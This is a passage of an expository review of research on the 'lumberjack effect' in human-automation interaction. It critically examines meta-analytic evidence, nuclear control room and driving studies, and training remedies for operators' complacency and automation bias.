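The same experiment gives little reason to think that the execution aid made people worse at catching mistakes. Of the 18 students who accepted the one wrong diagnosis, six had the diagnosis aid, seven the recommendation aid and five the execution aid, which was the most automated. These numbers do not differ significantly. Nearly everyone without an aid got this fault right, so having an aid made a large difference, but its degree of automation made no visible difference. With only 14 students per group, the experiment cannot rule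 out a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points between the aids.

The execution aid did affect how people checked diagnoses. To verify the hardest ones, students had to operate the controls and watch what happened, as well as read the displays. Users of the execution aid skipped more of these steps. They never had to operate the controls to repair a fault, and Manzey and colleagues suggested that this habit carried over to checking.

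### Turning 18 studies into one average

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that made the lumberjack effect a standard finding. The effect is named after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The researchers found 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation, including the life-support experiment.

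A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of these studies had reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used only the order of the results. For each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people did, recording a tie wherever the study had found no significant difference. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when more automation always went with better results, to −1, when it always went with worse ones.

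To calculate tau, take every pair of conditions. Score a pair +1 if the more automated condition did better, −1 if it did worse and 0 if they tied. If the scores add up to *S*, there are *P* pairs and *t* of them tied, then

tau = *S* / √(*P* × (*P* − *t*)).

Manzey's experiment had four conditions, which make six pairs. While the automation worked, performance was best with the execution aid, tied between the diagnosis and recommendation aids, and worst with manual work. Five pairs therefore score +1 and one is a tie, so tau is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. Only the three aided groups count for manual work after the aid was gone. Users of the diagnosis and recommendation aids tied, and users of the execution aid did worse than both, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

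Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each type of result and tested whether the average differed from zero. Each test was one-tailed, so it could detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

| Result | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Same task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
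| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The benefit of automation that works is well established. Only one of the 16 studies found that people did worse with more of it.

It is less certain that more autonomous automation worsens performance after a breakdown. Five of the nine studies found that it did, two found no relation, and two had positive scores, one of them barely above zero. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the opposite result, would give a *p* of about 0.06. Manzey and colleagues describe such a result in an earlier experiment with nearly the same simulation, in which people recovered better after using an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. These people had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because the aid gave them a fixed time in which to object.

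The nine studies are not independent. Endsley or Kaber worked on four of them, and at least three others used versions of the life-support simulation. If a simulation used in several studies exaggerated how much performance drops when automation fails, the average would include that exaggeration several times.

The figures for situation awareness and workload are weaker still. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) called the effect on situation awareness weak and added that a correlation does not show that lost awareness causes the poor recovery. The *p* value for workload appears to be an error, because the *t* value printed beside it (−1.28, from 12 studies) corresponds to a *p* of about 0.11.

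### Breakdowns and silent failures

The result for breakdowns covers only complete automation failures, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. They did not have to notice that anything was wrong.

The meta-analysis counts silent failures and wrong advice only as part of situation awareness. Onnasch and colleagues combined direct tests, such as questions about the state of the system, with omission and commission errors. They reasoned that anyone who follows wrong advice has not realised that the automation made a mistake. That is often true, but the resulting average of −0.29 mixes what people knew with what they did, so it cannot be read as a fall in the detection rate.

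The score for Manzey's experiment illustrates the difficulty. Its tau for situation awareness is −0.71, which is exactly what the formula gives if the students without an aid did best and the three aided groups tied (−3/√(6 × 3) = −0.71). The wrong diagnosis produced this pattern. The score therefore reflects the difference between having an aid and having none, and does not show whether more automation is worse than less. If this study had scored zero, as a comparison of the three aids supports, the average for all 11 studies would shrink to −0.23 and the one-tailed *p* would rise to about 0.09.

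Competing tasks may also matter more for silent failures than for breakdowns. In the 1993 flight simulation, volunteers missed many silent failures only when they had other tasks to do. Onnasch and colleagues found that the number of competing tasks made no difference to the trade-off, although they had few studies to compare. That would make sense if operators struggle after a breakdown mainly because they lack practice or knowledge, since having fewer tasks would not give them either.

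To distinguish failure detection from performance after a return to manual work, an experiment has to measure each separately. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) did this in a simulated submarine control room, where people tracked vessels with automation that either recommended actions or carried them out.

### Is there a boundary between informing and deciding?

Onnasch and colleagues also claimed that people become much more vulnerable once the machine moves from analysing information to choosing an action. They selected six studies that compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that chose an action or carried it out. In these studies, the average tau rose from +0.51 to +0.68 for routine performance and fell from −0.34 to −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown.

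Their explanation resembles the one Endsley and Kiris gave. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who chooses each action should therefore keep a better picture of the system than one who approves the machine's choice. The resulting advice was to keep operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern.

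The figure of −0.90 is much less solid than it looks because only two of the six studies had results for work by hand after a breakdown. They are Manzey's experiment, with a tau of −0.82, and a 2011 study by Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, with a tau of −1. Both came from the same Berlin department and used the same simulation. The other four studies, including the icing and targeting experiments described earlier, did not contribute to the figure.

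Neither study's results match the boundary proposed in the meta-analysis. In Manzey's experiment, users of the recommendation aid recovered as well as users of the diagnosis aid, even though the recommendation aid crossed that boundary by choosing actions for them. Recovery was worse only with the execution aid, which suggests that the boundary lies between choosing an action and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber's results also suggest that carrying out the action is the part that matters for recovery.

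The 2011 study could not locate the boundary because it compared a diagnosis aid with an execution aid and tested nothing in between. Its 32 students each worked one session by day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Those with the execution aid had considerably more trouble working by hand at night than by day, and those with the diagnosis aid did not. An effect that shows up mainly in exhausted people matters in a hospital or on a ship, but it is a narrow basis for a general rule about the design of automation. Without this study, the average for the other eight would be −0.25, with a one-tailed *p* of about 0.07.

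Surprisingly, the exhausted students tested at night checked the aid more thoroughly than the rested ones, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings compared with 92 per cent. Of the students given a wrong diagnosis, seven of 16 accepted it by day and one of 16 at night. Reichenbach and colleagues thought that tired people had compensated by taking more care. As in the 2012 experiment, the degree of automation had no effect on how many accepted the wrong diagnosis.

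The boundary may still exist for wrong advice. Some experiments found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, though one on aircraft icing did not find this. In all of these experiments, the automation was still running but misleading people, so the results cannot show how well people recover when it breaks down.

Onnasch and colleagues had better grounds for questioning another piece of design advice, that a medium degree of automation is best. Endsley and Kiris had suggested that a medium degree could bring most of the benefits while keeping the operator involved. On average, gains and losses rose together, with no sign of a degree that brought gains without losses. However, the method tests only for a steady rise or fall, so it could not have shown such a degree very clearly.

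### What the ranking leaves out

A barely significant result gets the same rank as an enormous one. The loss that Manzey and colleagues called weak scored −0.82, the most extreme value possible for three conditions when two of them tie. A study with two conditions can only score −1, 0 or +1. The average therefore reflects how many studies found harm more than how large the harm was.

The opposite error is also possible, since a small study can easily miss a real difference, which the method then records as a tie. Onnasch and colleagues noted that they might have underestimated some trends for this reason. It is hard to say which error is larger, but if a breakdown does moderate harm and most studies were small, the missed differences probably matter more.

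Designers who look only at tau can miss effects that do not rise or fall steadily with the degree of automation. Endsley and Kaber reported that people recovered worse when the computer had carried out the actions for them. Yet their study's tau for work after a breakdown is 0.03, because ranking its many divisions of labour by harm gives a different order from ranking them by automation.

For a designer, tau's biggest limitation is that it has no units, so it cannot show whether the gain from more automation outweighs the loss. That depends on the size of both and on how often the automation fails. In Manzey's experiment, the execution aid saved about 7.5 seconds of repair time per fault compared with the less automated aids. If it failed on one fault in 100, its users would have to lose more than 12 minutes on that fault, compared with users of a less automated aid, before the savings on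 the other 99 disappeared.

On those terms, a very small loss of skill would be well worth accepting. But seconds are the wrong measure if the crew of a space capsule has only a few minutes of breathable air. The lumberjack effect can be real, but designers can learn very little from it until someone estimates how much harm the drop in performance would do when the automation fails.

### Tests outside the meta-analysis

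Wickens described an experiment on this question in his NASA talk. People operated a simulated robotic arm, of the sort astronauts use, and had to move a load past obstacles while watching three camera views. One group did this entirely by hand, a second saw an orange line marking the best path, and a third had an autopilot that followed the line. Everyone first practised for several hours with correct guidance and then completed six more trials without a problem. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The warning of nearby obstacles also failed.

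More automation made people faster and more accurate when the coordinates were right. When the coordinates were wrong, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often for the people with the autopilot. The people with only the line got most of the benefit and were hardly worse off when it failed.

This failure was silent, which makes the experiment more relevant to missed failures than most of the studies in the meta-analysis. But collisions depend on more than whether the operator notices the failure. An autopilot carries on into the table unless somebody stops it, while an arm under manual control goes only where its operator moves it. An equally inattentive person could therefore have more collisions with the autopilot. This distinction hardly matters for preventing collisions, but it matters a great deal for judging whether autonomy dulls attention.

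The robotic arm study is also not independent confirmation, because the meta-analysis already included it as an unpublished study. It supplied the lowest situation awareness score, −1.

Wickens described a second experiment, with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and it was right for several blocks before its advice put one aircraft in the path of another. People handled this first failure markedly worse than they handled conflicts when the aid was right. The study didn't test how people handled the failure of a less automated aid, so it shows that a highly automated aid can hurt performance when it fails, but not that a simpler one would have hurt it less. Wickens acknowledged this and said the full experiment remained to be done.

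The lumberjack effect predicts that the benefit of more automation should shrink or reverse when the automation fails. A 2022 master's thesis at Wright State University tested this directly by having people supervise simulated drones at three degrees of automation. The automation worked normally for one group and failed for the other. Both the degree of automation and its reliability affected performance, but the effect of more automation did not detectably differ between the groups, so the experiment did not support the prediction.

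One thesis cannot overturn a pattern across many studies. Interactions usually take many more participants to detect than simple differences do, and the thesis's participants all worked at all three degrees of automation, so practice at one could have carried over to another. Still, the thesis weakens the idea that any reasonable experiment will reproduce the trade-off. A study of professional operators in a nuclear control room simulator also found no trade-off, so results from students in laboratories may not fully apply to experienced people doing their own jobs.

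## Do the findings hold for professionals in realistic work?

Professionals also miss automation failures, though perhaps not as many as students do. Researchers disagree about whether a higher degree of automation makes professionals worse at handling its failures. The best-known study to find no such harm took place in a simulated nuclear control room. It was small, and its crews apparently never had to catch the automation making a mistake, so it does not settle the disagreement.

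### Pilots

In 1998, Singh and colleagues found that pilots also missed automation failures, but fewer than non-pilots did. In 2001, Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman found a similar problem among pilots using a real cockpit alerting system.

The second result matters because a simplified flight simulation may understate the value of expertise. Knowing how engines behave does little to help a pilot monitor an abstract gauge whose pointer jumps for no reason. Studies of professionals doing more familiar work have found similar results. Mosier's pilots missed 55 per cent of the failures that their automation did not announce, and on one conflict, air traffic controllers did worse with an imperfect aid than by hand.

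This evidence suggests that professionals who rely on automation miss things. The lumberjack effect concerns a separate question, whether they would cope better if the automation did less for them. The controllers' experiment bears on that question because it compared using an aid with working by hand, but there is little other such evidence from professionals.

### Four studies out of 18

In 2018, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis included anyone other than students. One used air traffic controllers, another used commercial pilots, and the other two used military personnel, whose expertise covered the task only partly or not at all.

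These four studies show no consistent effect. Their taus for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, and the tau for situation awareness was 0 in all three studies that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work, and that the meta-analysis should have included a warning to designers about this.

They were right about the lack of evidence, but the same four studies are no better as evidence against the effect. Only the study of controllers measured manual performance after the automation failed. The scores of 0 may also reflect small samples. Calhoun's study of drone operators had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell's had three for each degree of automation. Participants in both studies tended to do worse with more automation (*p* = 0.16 and 0.07), and the controllers tended to do worse with an unreliable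 aid (*p* = 0.14). Three weak results in the same direction do not establish an effect, but they are not findings of no effect either.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a study of licensed nuclear operators. The data appear to come from an experiment run in 2002, long before the meta-analysis, and the original researchers did not design it to test the lumberjack effect.

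Eight crews of three tested the valves that relieve excess pressure in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant behind it. Each crew worked with four degrees of automation, from carrying out the procedure by hand to using the most automated of three versions of a computerised procedure system.

Each scenario began with about half an hour of testing, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves had shut again. One pilot valve always failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew could respond by closing a separate block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak or a failed cooling pump, then caused the relief valves to open. Later the reactor shut down automatically, which opened them again. Both times, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant and a rapid fall in temperature. The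 four scenarios differed in which valve failed and what disturbance followed, and the experimenters randomly matched scenarios to degrees of automation.

The results were mixed.

| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Time to respond | No significant effect |
| Task performance | No significant effect |
| Workload | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness, from a questionnaire | Better (30% of the variation) |
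| Operators' ratings of feeling out of the loop | Worse (20% of the variation) |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse (41% of the variation) |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack model and that the model had "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied with Angelina Sebok in the same issue of the journal. Their paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), made five objections. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their conclusions, and the argument resumed in 2024.

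### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues argued that the stuck valve was a fault in the plant and that the procedure system never failed. A proper test would have required the system to become unavailable without warning or make errors, such as suggesting a wrong step. An aid that keeps working while the crew deals with a broken valve might well help them, so it would not be surprising if more automation did no harm.

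Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve did stop the automation, because the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met. Automation in real plants often fails this way, because it meets a situation that its designers did not provide for. A critic who agreed with most of the other objections accepted this as an ordinary kind of automation failure.

The critics' definition seems too strict here, because when an aid stalls halfway through a procedure, operators have to find out why and carry on without it, whether the cause is a faulty valve or a software bug. But the system stopped at the problem, and nothing in the researchers' description suggests that it gave wrong advice or wrongly reported that the valve had closed. The experiment therefore tested how crews recover after an aid stops, and has no bearing on whether they notice an aid that is silently wrong.

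It is also unclear how much of the crews' performance depended on the stalled procedure, because the disturbance and the reactor shutdown came later, when the crew's main job was to control the plant. In a 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning listed what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance, with no entry in the column for manual work after a breakdown. In their 2020 article, they treated it as a test of performance under failure.

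The crews also met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios. If the order of the automation conditions was balanced across crews, only two crews met the fault for the first time with each degree of automation, and the other results came from crews who had already seen it. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the task had not become easy, since some crews never found the block valve solution and others applied it late. Performance therefore left room for differences to show, but the fault was no longer a surprise after the first scenario, and experienced operators may do worst with a failure they have never met.

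### Can a null result show that there is no effect?

With eight crews, a comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller effect could easily go undetected, even if it mattered a great deal in a plant. Wickens and colleagues therefore wanted Jamieson and Skraaning to report the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

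Jamieson and Skraaning rightly objected to calculating statistical power from an observed result, since this only restates the *p* value, but they conceded that the power for response time and task performance may have been low. They then added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which they said raised the power to 94 per cent. The effect of automation was still not significant for response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70).

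The larger analysis is a much better answer than the original one, though a critic who repeated the complaint about sample size in 2024 did not mention it. The larger analysis makes a large effect unlikely in these scenarios. Smaller effects remain possible, because the 94 per cent power applies to an effect of an assumed size and a high *p* value does not measure how close an effect is to zero.

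To show that extra automation does no meaningful harm, researchers would have to decide how much harm would matter. Suppose that a ten-second delay in closing the block valve is acceptable and a one-minute delay is not. If the plausible range for the effect ran from five seconds faster to eight seconds slower, a plant's operator could treat the versions as equivalent. If it ran from 40 seconds faster to 70 seconds slower, the *p* value might be much the same, but the study could not rule out an unacceptable delay.

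Another approach, which one commentator recommended in 2024, is to calculate a Bayes factor. This compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit a specified effect. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the result would depend on subjective assumptions about the effect. It does, but anyone who calls an effect absent has to say what size of effect they mean.

Their stronger argument is that the lumberjack effect is a universal prediction, so one realistic setting where it fails counts against it. Their critics treat it as a matter of probability, in which more automation raises the chance of trouble and other factors, such as competing tasks, training and a clear display, raise or lower it. On that reading a single null result does not refute the effect, but the effect is also less useful to a designer, who would need to know whether the factors in a particular control room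 cancel it. The meta-analysis cannot provide that information.

Critics also cite accidents as proof that the problem exists outside the laboratory. By one classification, operators had lost track of the situation in 58 per cent of 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected. These cases show that this can happen to experienced crews, but not that less automation would have prevented the accidents, because the collection leaves out the flights on which automation helped.

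### What the operators knew and what they felt

The situation awareness questionnaire was unusual. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight process readings on a six-point scale, and the researchers scored whether each rating agreed with expert judgement. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. An operator could also score well from general knowledge of the plant. Because the ratings came at the end, a crew that had been confused for 20 minutes could score as well as one that had understood the problem from the start.

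Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire by arguing that stopping a realistic simulation to question the operators would disrupt their work. They also noted that the questionnaire grew out of an earlier method, which tracked the displays operators looked at and whose scores had correlated with an established test. They added that there was no proven measure of situation awareness in process control, and that the meta-analysis had also relied on indirect measures.

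They have a point about the meta-analysis, which counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. This weakens the meta-analysis's average but doesn't strengthen the questionnaire. The correlation supports the older eye-tracking method more than the ratings that replaced it. The result is good evidence that operators with more automation agreed better with experts about which readings were important, but it is unclear whether they also knew what the readings were.

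The trend towards higher scores had a *p* of 0.01. A critic noted that the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped, but this is weak evidence against the trend. Every crew worked in all four conditions, and the intervals include differences between operators that the statistical test removes.

The operators, however, reported that they found it harder to cooperate with the more automated versions and felt more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought the study had given these ratings too little weight, since the ratings addressed the research question most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack model predicts performance, not feelings, and that operators may dislike a system simply because it is new.

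Each side gave more weight to the questionnaire that favoured its case. The opinions are useful to a designer, since experienced operators may foresee problems that did not arise in the four scenarios, but they are not evidence that performance fell. Manzey's students' trust ratings recovered after a failure while their checking stayed thorough, which shows that ratings can differ substantially from behaviour.

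### The missing half of the trade-off

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the nuclear study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. This objection is valid but limited, because comparing degrees of automation during a failure is enough to show whether more automation makes failures harder to handle.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes an earlier Norwegian-French experiment that partly fills the gap. The experiment tested automated procedures in a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF. Routine work was more efficient with automation, and the degree of automation had no detectable effect on performance under failure, situation awareness or workload. This is contrary to the lumberjack effect, which predicts that such a gain comes with worse performance under failure. But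 the reported statistics imply only six participants. Most were engineers, not licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

The same talk described a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with faults. The researchers expected operators to lose track of events. They found 17 probable cases of this, but after experts studied the cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The analysis did not include a comparison with a less automated plant, so it can't show whether the operators would have done better with less automation.

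### Ranking real automation

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank automation in a real plant. In a 1998 experiment, experts classified six realistic nuclear scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check this classification against records of how often and how long automatic devices ran, and how often operators took over from them manually. Different formulas gave different answers, and the two researchers could justify almost any ranking.

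Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report which found that several airlines similarly began with strict definitions of levels of automation and then dropped them. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in many combinations that do not form a single scale from less to more automation.

This is a serious problem for applying the lumberjack effect to a whole cockpit or power station. It is less serious for a designer choosing between two versions of one aid, such as a program that recommends a valve setting and one that also makes the change. The second is clearly more automated, so the designer can ask whether the crew recovers less well from a failure when using it.

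### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the definition in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly, as a breakdown of the aid alone, or too broadly, as anything the operator did not expect. After reviewing three aviation safety events, they proposed a taxonomy with three main groups:

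- Elementary failures, in which the automation itself loses a function, for example through a programming error or a loss of power.
- Systemic failures, in which the automation does what its designers intended but a connected part lets it down, as when a faulty sensor sends it wrong data.
- Breakdowns in interaction, in which the design misleads operators or hides something from them, such as a change of mode.

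They put slips and misconceptions by people and organisations, including those due to poor training, in a separate group.

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* shows the problem with defining automation failure narrowly as a malfunction. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning as designed, and the autopilot correctly steered along a track that was in the wrong place. By that definition the autopilot did not fail, but the officers needed to notice that it was taking them towards a shoal.

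Under this classification, the stuck valve in the nuclear study is probably a systemic failure, which answers the complaint that it was not an automation failure. This does not mean the failure was silent, because the taxonomy sorts failures by their cause, not by the signs operators notice. A faulty sensor, for example, may set off an alarm or produce a believable wrong number, so an experimenter has to choose both the cause of a failure and its signs.

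The taxonomy drew fifteen commentaries in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Several supported its main complaint, that experiments use too few kinds of failure. Two commentators who classified 93 failures from research on automated driving found systemic failures in only two studies. Laboratory failures also tend to occur at random, so a participant can learn how often the aid fails but not when. Professionals may learn, for example, that an aid performs poorly in bad weather and watch it more closely then. If so, experiments with random failures underestimate what experienced operators can do.

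Other commentators thought the taxonomy mixed causes with effects. For example, an operator who switches off the automation by accident commits a slip, but a badly placed button may have caused it. The sharpest objection was that nobody had shown people respond differently to the 13 kinds of failure on the original list. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this. They said they had built the list to help researchers design realistic experiments, not to explain accidents, and that they were already studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

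### Partly automated cars

Many drivers of partly automated cars supervise automatic steering and speed control in real traffic for years, though they are not usually professionals. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared partly automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

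The meta-analysis found no significant difference in mental workload with the automation on, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as using a phone. None of these outcomes measures how often drivers detect failures, and the meta-analysis excluded studies that covered only the moment when a driver takes over.

Workload has the least bearing on detection. Some of the studies measured it with a test in which drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. Although the test has "detection" in its name, its signals are frequent and unrelated to the car, so it measures a driver's spare mental capacity rather than whether the driver would notice the car drifting out of its lane.

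Changes over time in this test may be more relevant. Biondi and colleagues tested 71 drivers on the road for 160 minutes and found no overall difference between automated and manual driving, but the drivers' responses slowed more quickly with the automation on. This pattern resembles the vigilance decrement.

Where drivers look matters more, because a driver who is reading a message cannot see the car approach a barrier. How much it matters depends on how quickly the failure develops. A three-second glance at a screen makes little difference if the car takes ten seconds to leave its lane, but a large difference if it takes two. Drivers can also miss a failure while looking at the road, just as Manzey's students opened the right readings and missed the contradiction.

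The studies also produced conflicting results. Dunn and colleagues recorded two groups of drivers for at least a year. A group of 30 looked away from the road more and did more with their hands and eyes when the automation was on. The other group, of 120 drivers, showed no such difference. Samuel and colleagues put 36 young drivers in a simulator and found that those with automation glanced towards likely hazards as much as those driving by hand.

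In two of the road studies, drivers who were used to the automation spent more time on other activities while it was on. This is consistent with learned carelessness, but people who like to use their phones may also be more eager to buy and use automation. Researchers would have to stage failures, as de Waard and colleagues did in their simulated platoon, to learn whether such drivers miss more of them.

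## What helps operators catch rare failures?

Operators who experience a few automation failures in training catch more failures afterwards. Experiments have found much less benefit from extra practice, instructions to check the automation, or adding a second person. Researchers have tested nearly all of these measures on automation that fails several times in a session, so their effect on failures that happen once a month mostly has to be inferred.

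### Practice, reminders and a second person

In 2001, Singh and colleagues found that up to 60 minutes of extra practice did not prevent complacency in volunteers. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency in experts either. An hour of practice makes the work easier but gives the operator no new reason to expect a failure.

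Skitka tested three other remedies together in the follow-up experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the students who flew alone. This is surprising, because the students missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. Perhaps the co-pilots were too busy with their sums, or perhaps each student relied on the other as well as on the aid.

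Mosier and colleagues published a parallel experiment with professional two-pilot crews in 2001. The crews also made omission and commission errors, and some again remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had not shown. No pilots flew that simulation alone, so the experiment did not measure how much a second pilot helps. Neither experiment tested a colleague whose only job is to check the automation. That might work better, but it would double the hours of labour.

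Skitka also gave three groups of students different instructions. She told the first group that they could check the aid's messages against the gauges and the map, and the second that they must. She told the third group in addition that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong advice. None of the instructions reduced omission errors.

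For half of the students, the aid also added the word "Verify" to every message, which made no difference. Because the word appeared with both correct and incorrect messages, it didn't show students which ones to doubt.

Explaining the errors took only a few minutes, so even a modest benefit might be worth having. Mosier and colleagues found no benefit from similar training for professional crews, though. The students' training reduced only commission errors, perhaps because a message gives the operator something to check, while without a message the operator has to remember to look. The aid in the students' experiment made 12 mistakes in four flights, or about one every three minutes, so even the small benefit comes from a setting where failures were common.

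Wickens uses a model of where operators look that helps to explain these results. In simplified form,

attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is how hard it is to look there. Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to happen there, and value is how much the display matters to the task. Telling operators to check the display changes none of these much, but seeing a failure raises their expectancy.

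### Meeting failures in training

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper trained 24 participants on the simulated life-support system, with an aid that named each fault and recommended a repair. All of them learned that the aid could make mistakes, but only one of the two groups saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice.

The researchers scored each check by the share of necessary readings the participant opened between acknowledging the alarm and ordering the repair. Someone who opened two of four scored 0.5, and someone who ordered the repair at once scored 0.

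The people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly. Even so, five of the 24 participants (21 per cent) accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test, and those who checked less were more likely to do so. With two groups of 12, five errors would show a statistically significant benefit from the training only if all five came from the group that had not seen wrong diagnoses in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the training improved checking than that it prevented mistakes.

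The training also had a narrow effect. People who had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses did not check the system more often while the aid was reporting nothing wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether, conversely, people who had experienced missed alarms would also become more careful about diagnoses.

In one study, 24 engineering students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten, while the other half were only warned that it might fail. The students had to write down every fault, and the experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they had done, so anyone who overlooked a fault the aid had missed would find out.

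The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers counted an omission error if a student had not acknowledged an unreported fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its safe range.

| Training | Missed the first silent failure | Missed the second silent failure |
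|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 80% | 22% |
| Warning and two missed alarms | 18% | 18% |

The percentages correspond to eight of ten students against two of 11 at the first silent failure, a significant difference despite the tiny groups. The researchers excluded one student, and judging by the figures, data for a few others seem to be missing. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when all seemed well, the students who had met missed alarms also opened more readings, 19 a minute compared with 14.

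The extra looking may not explain the result, because the students who caught the first silent failure had not opened significantly more readings than those who missed it.

After one silent failure in the test, the students who had only heard a warning did about as well as the others, which is good evidence for a first-failure effect. In the 1993 flight simulation, a missed fault cleared by itself and volunteers learned little from it. But in the life-support simulation, a neglected fault drove the cabin's readings out of range, which made it much harder to ignore.

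Students who had experienced missed alarms learned to distrust the alarm function but kept trusting the diagnostic function, and the experience did not protect them from a wrong diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. On the first nine faults, those who later accepted it had opened an average of 49 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 89 per cent for those who rejected it. About a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed.

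Bahner and colleagues therefore advised trainers to include failures of every function an aid performs. Trainers can do this only for failures they know about, such as a missed alarm or a confusion between two faults. The effect is narrow, which suggests that rehearsing these failures may not help much with ones nobody has foreseen.

The training took no extra time, because the failures replaced correct cases in the same hour of practice. But the students took the test straight after training and met the first silent failure that same morning or afternoon. Neither experiment shows whether the benefit would last through a year without a failure. Operators might need refresher sessions, but these results don't show how often.

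### Making people answer for the result

Operators who expect to explain a missed failure to someone have more reason to look for failures. In a 2000 study of 181 students by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. In Mosier's earlier study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, check more and make fewer errors.

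Accountability affects whether operators catch rare failures. If an experimenter judges volunteers mainly on tracking, they have good reason to neglect the gauges. Operators accountable for the overall result still decide how to divide their attention, but a missed failure counts against them.

Holding operators accountable takes almost none of their time, but a supervisor needs something to judge. The students' aid made its mistakes within a single session. But if a machine fails at random once every 80 hours on average, about 61 per cent of 40-hour weeks will contain no failure, and an operator who never checked will have a perfect record for those weeks. A supervisor could inspect logs of the checks, but Manzey's click logs showed that people can open the right readings without taking them in.

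### Handing the task back for a while

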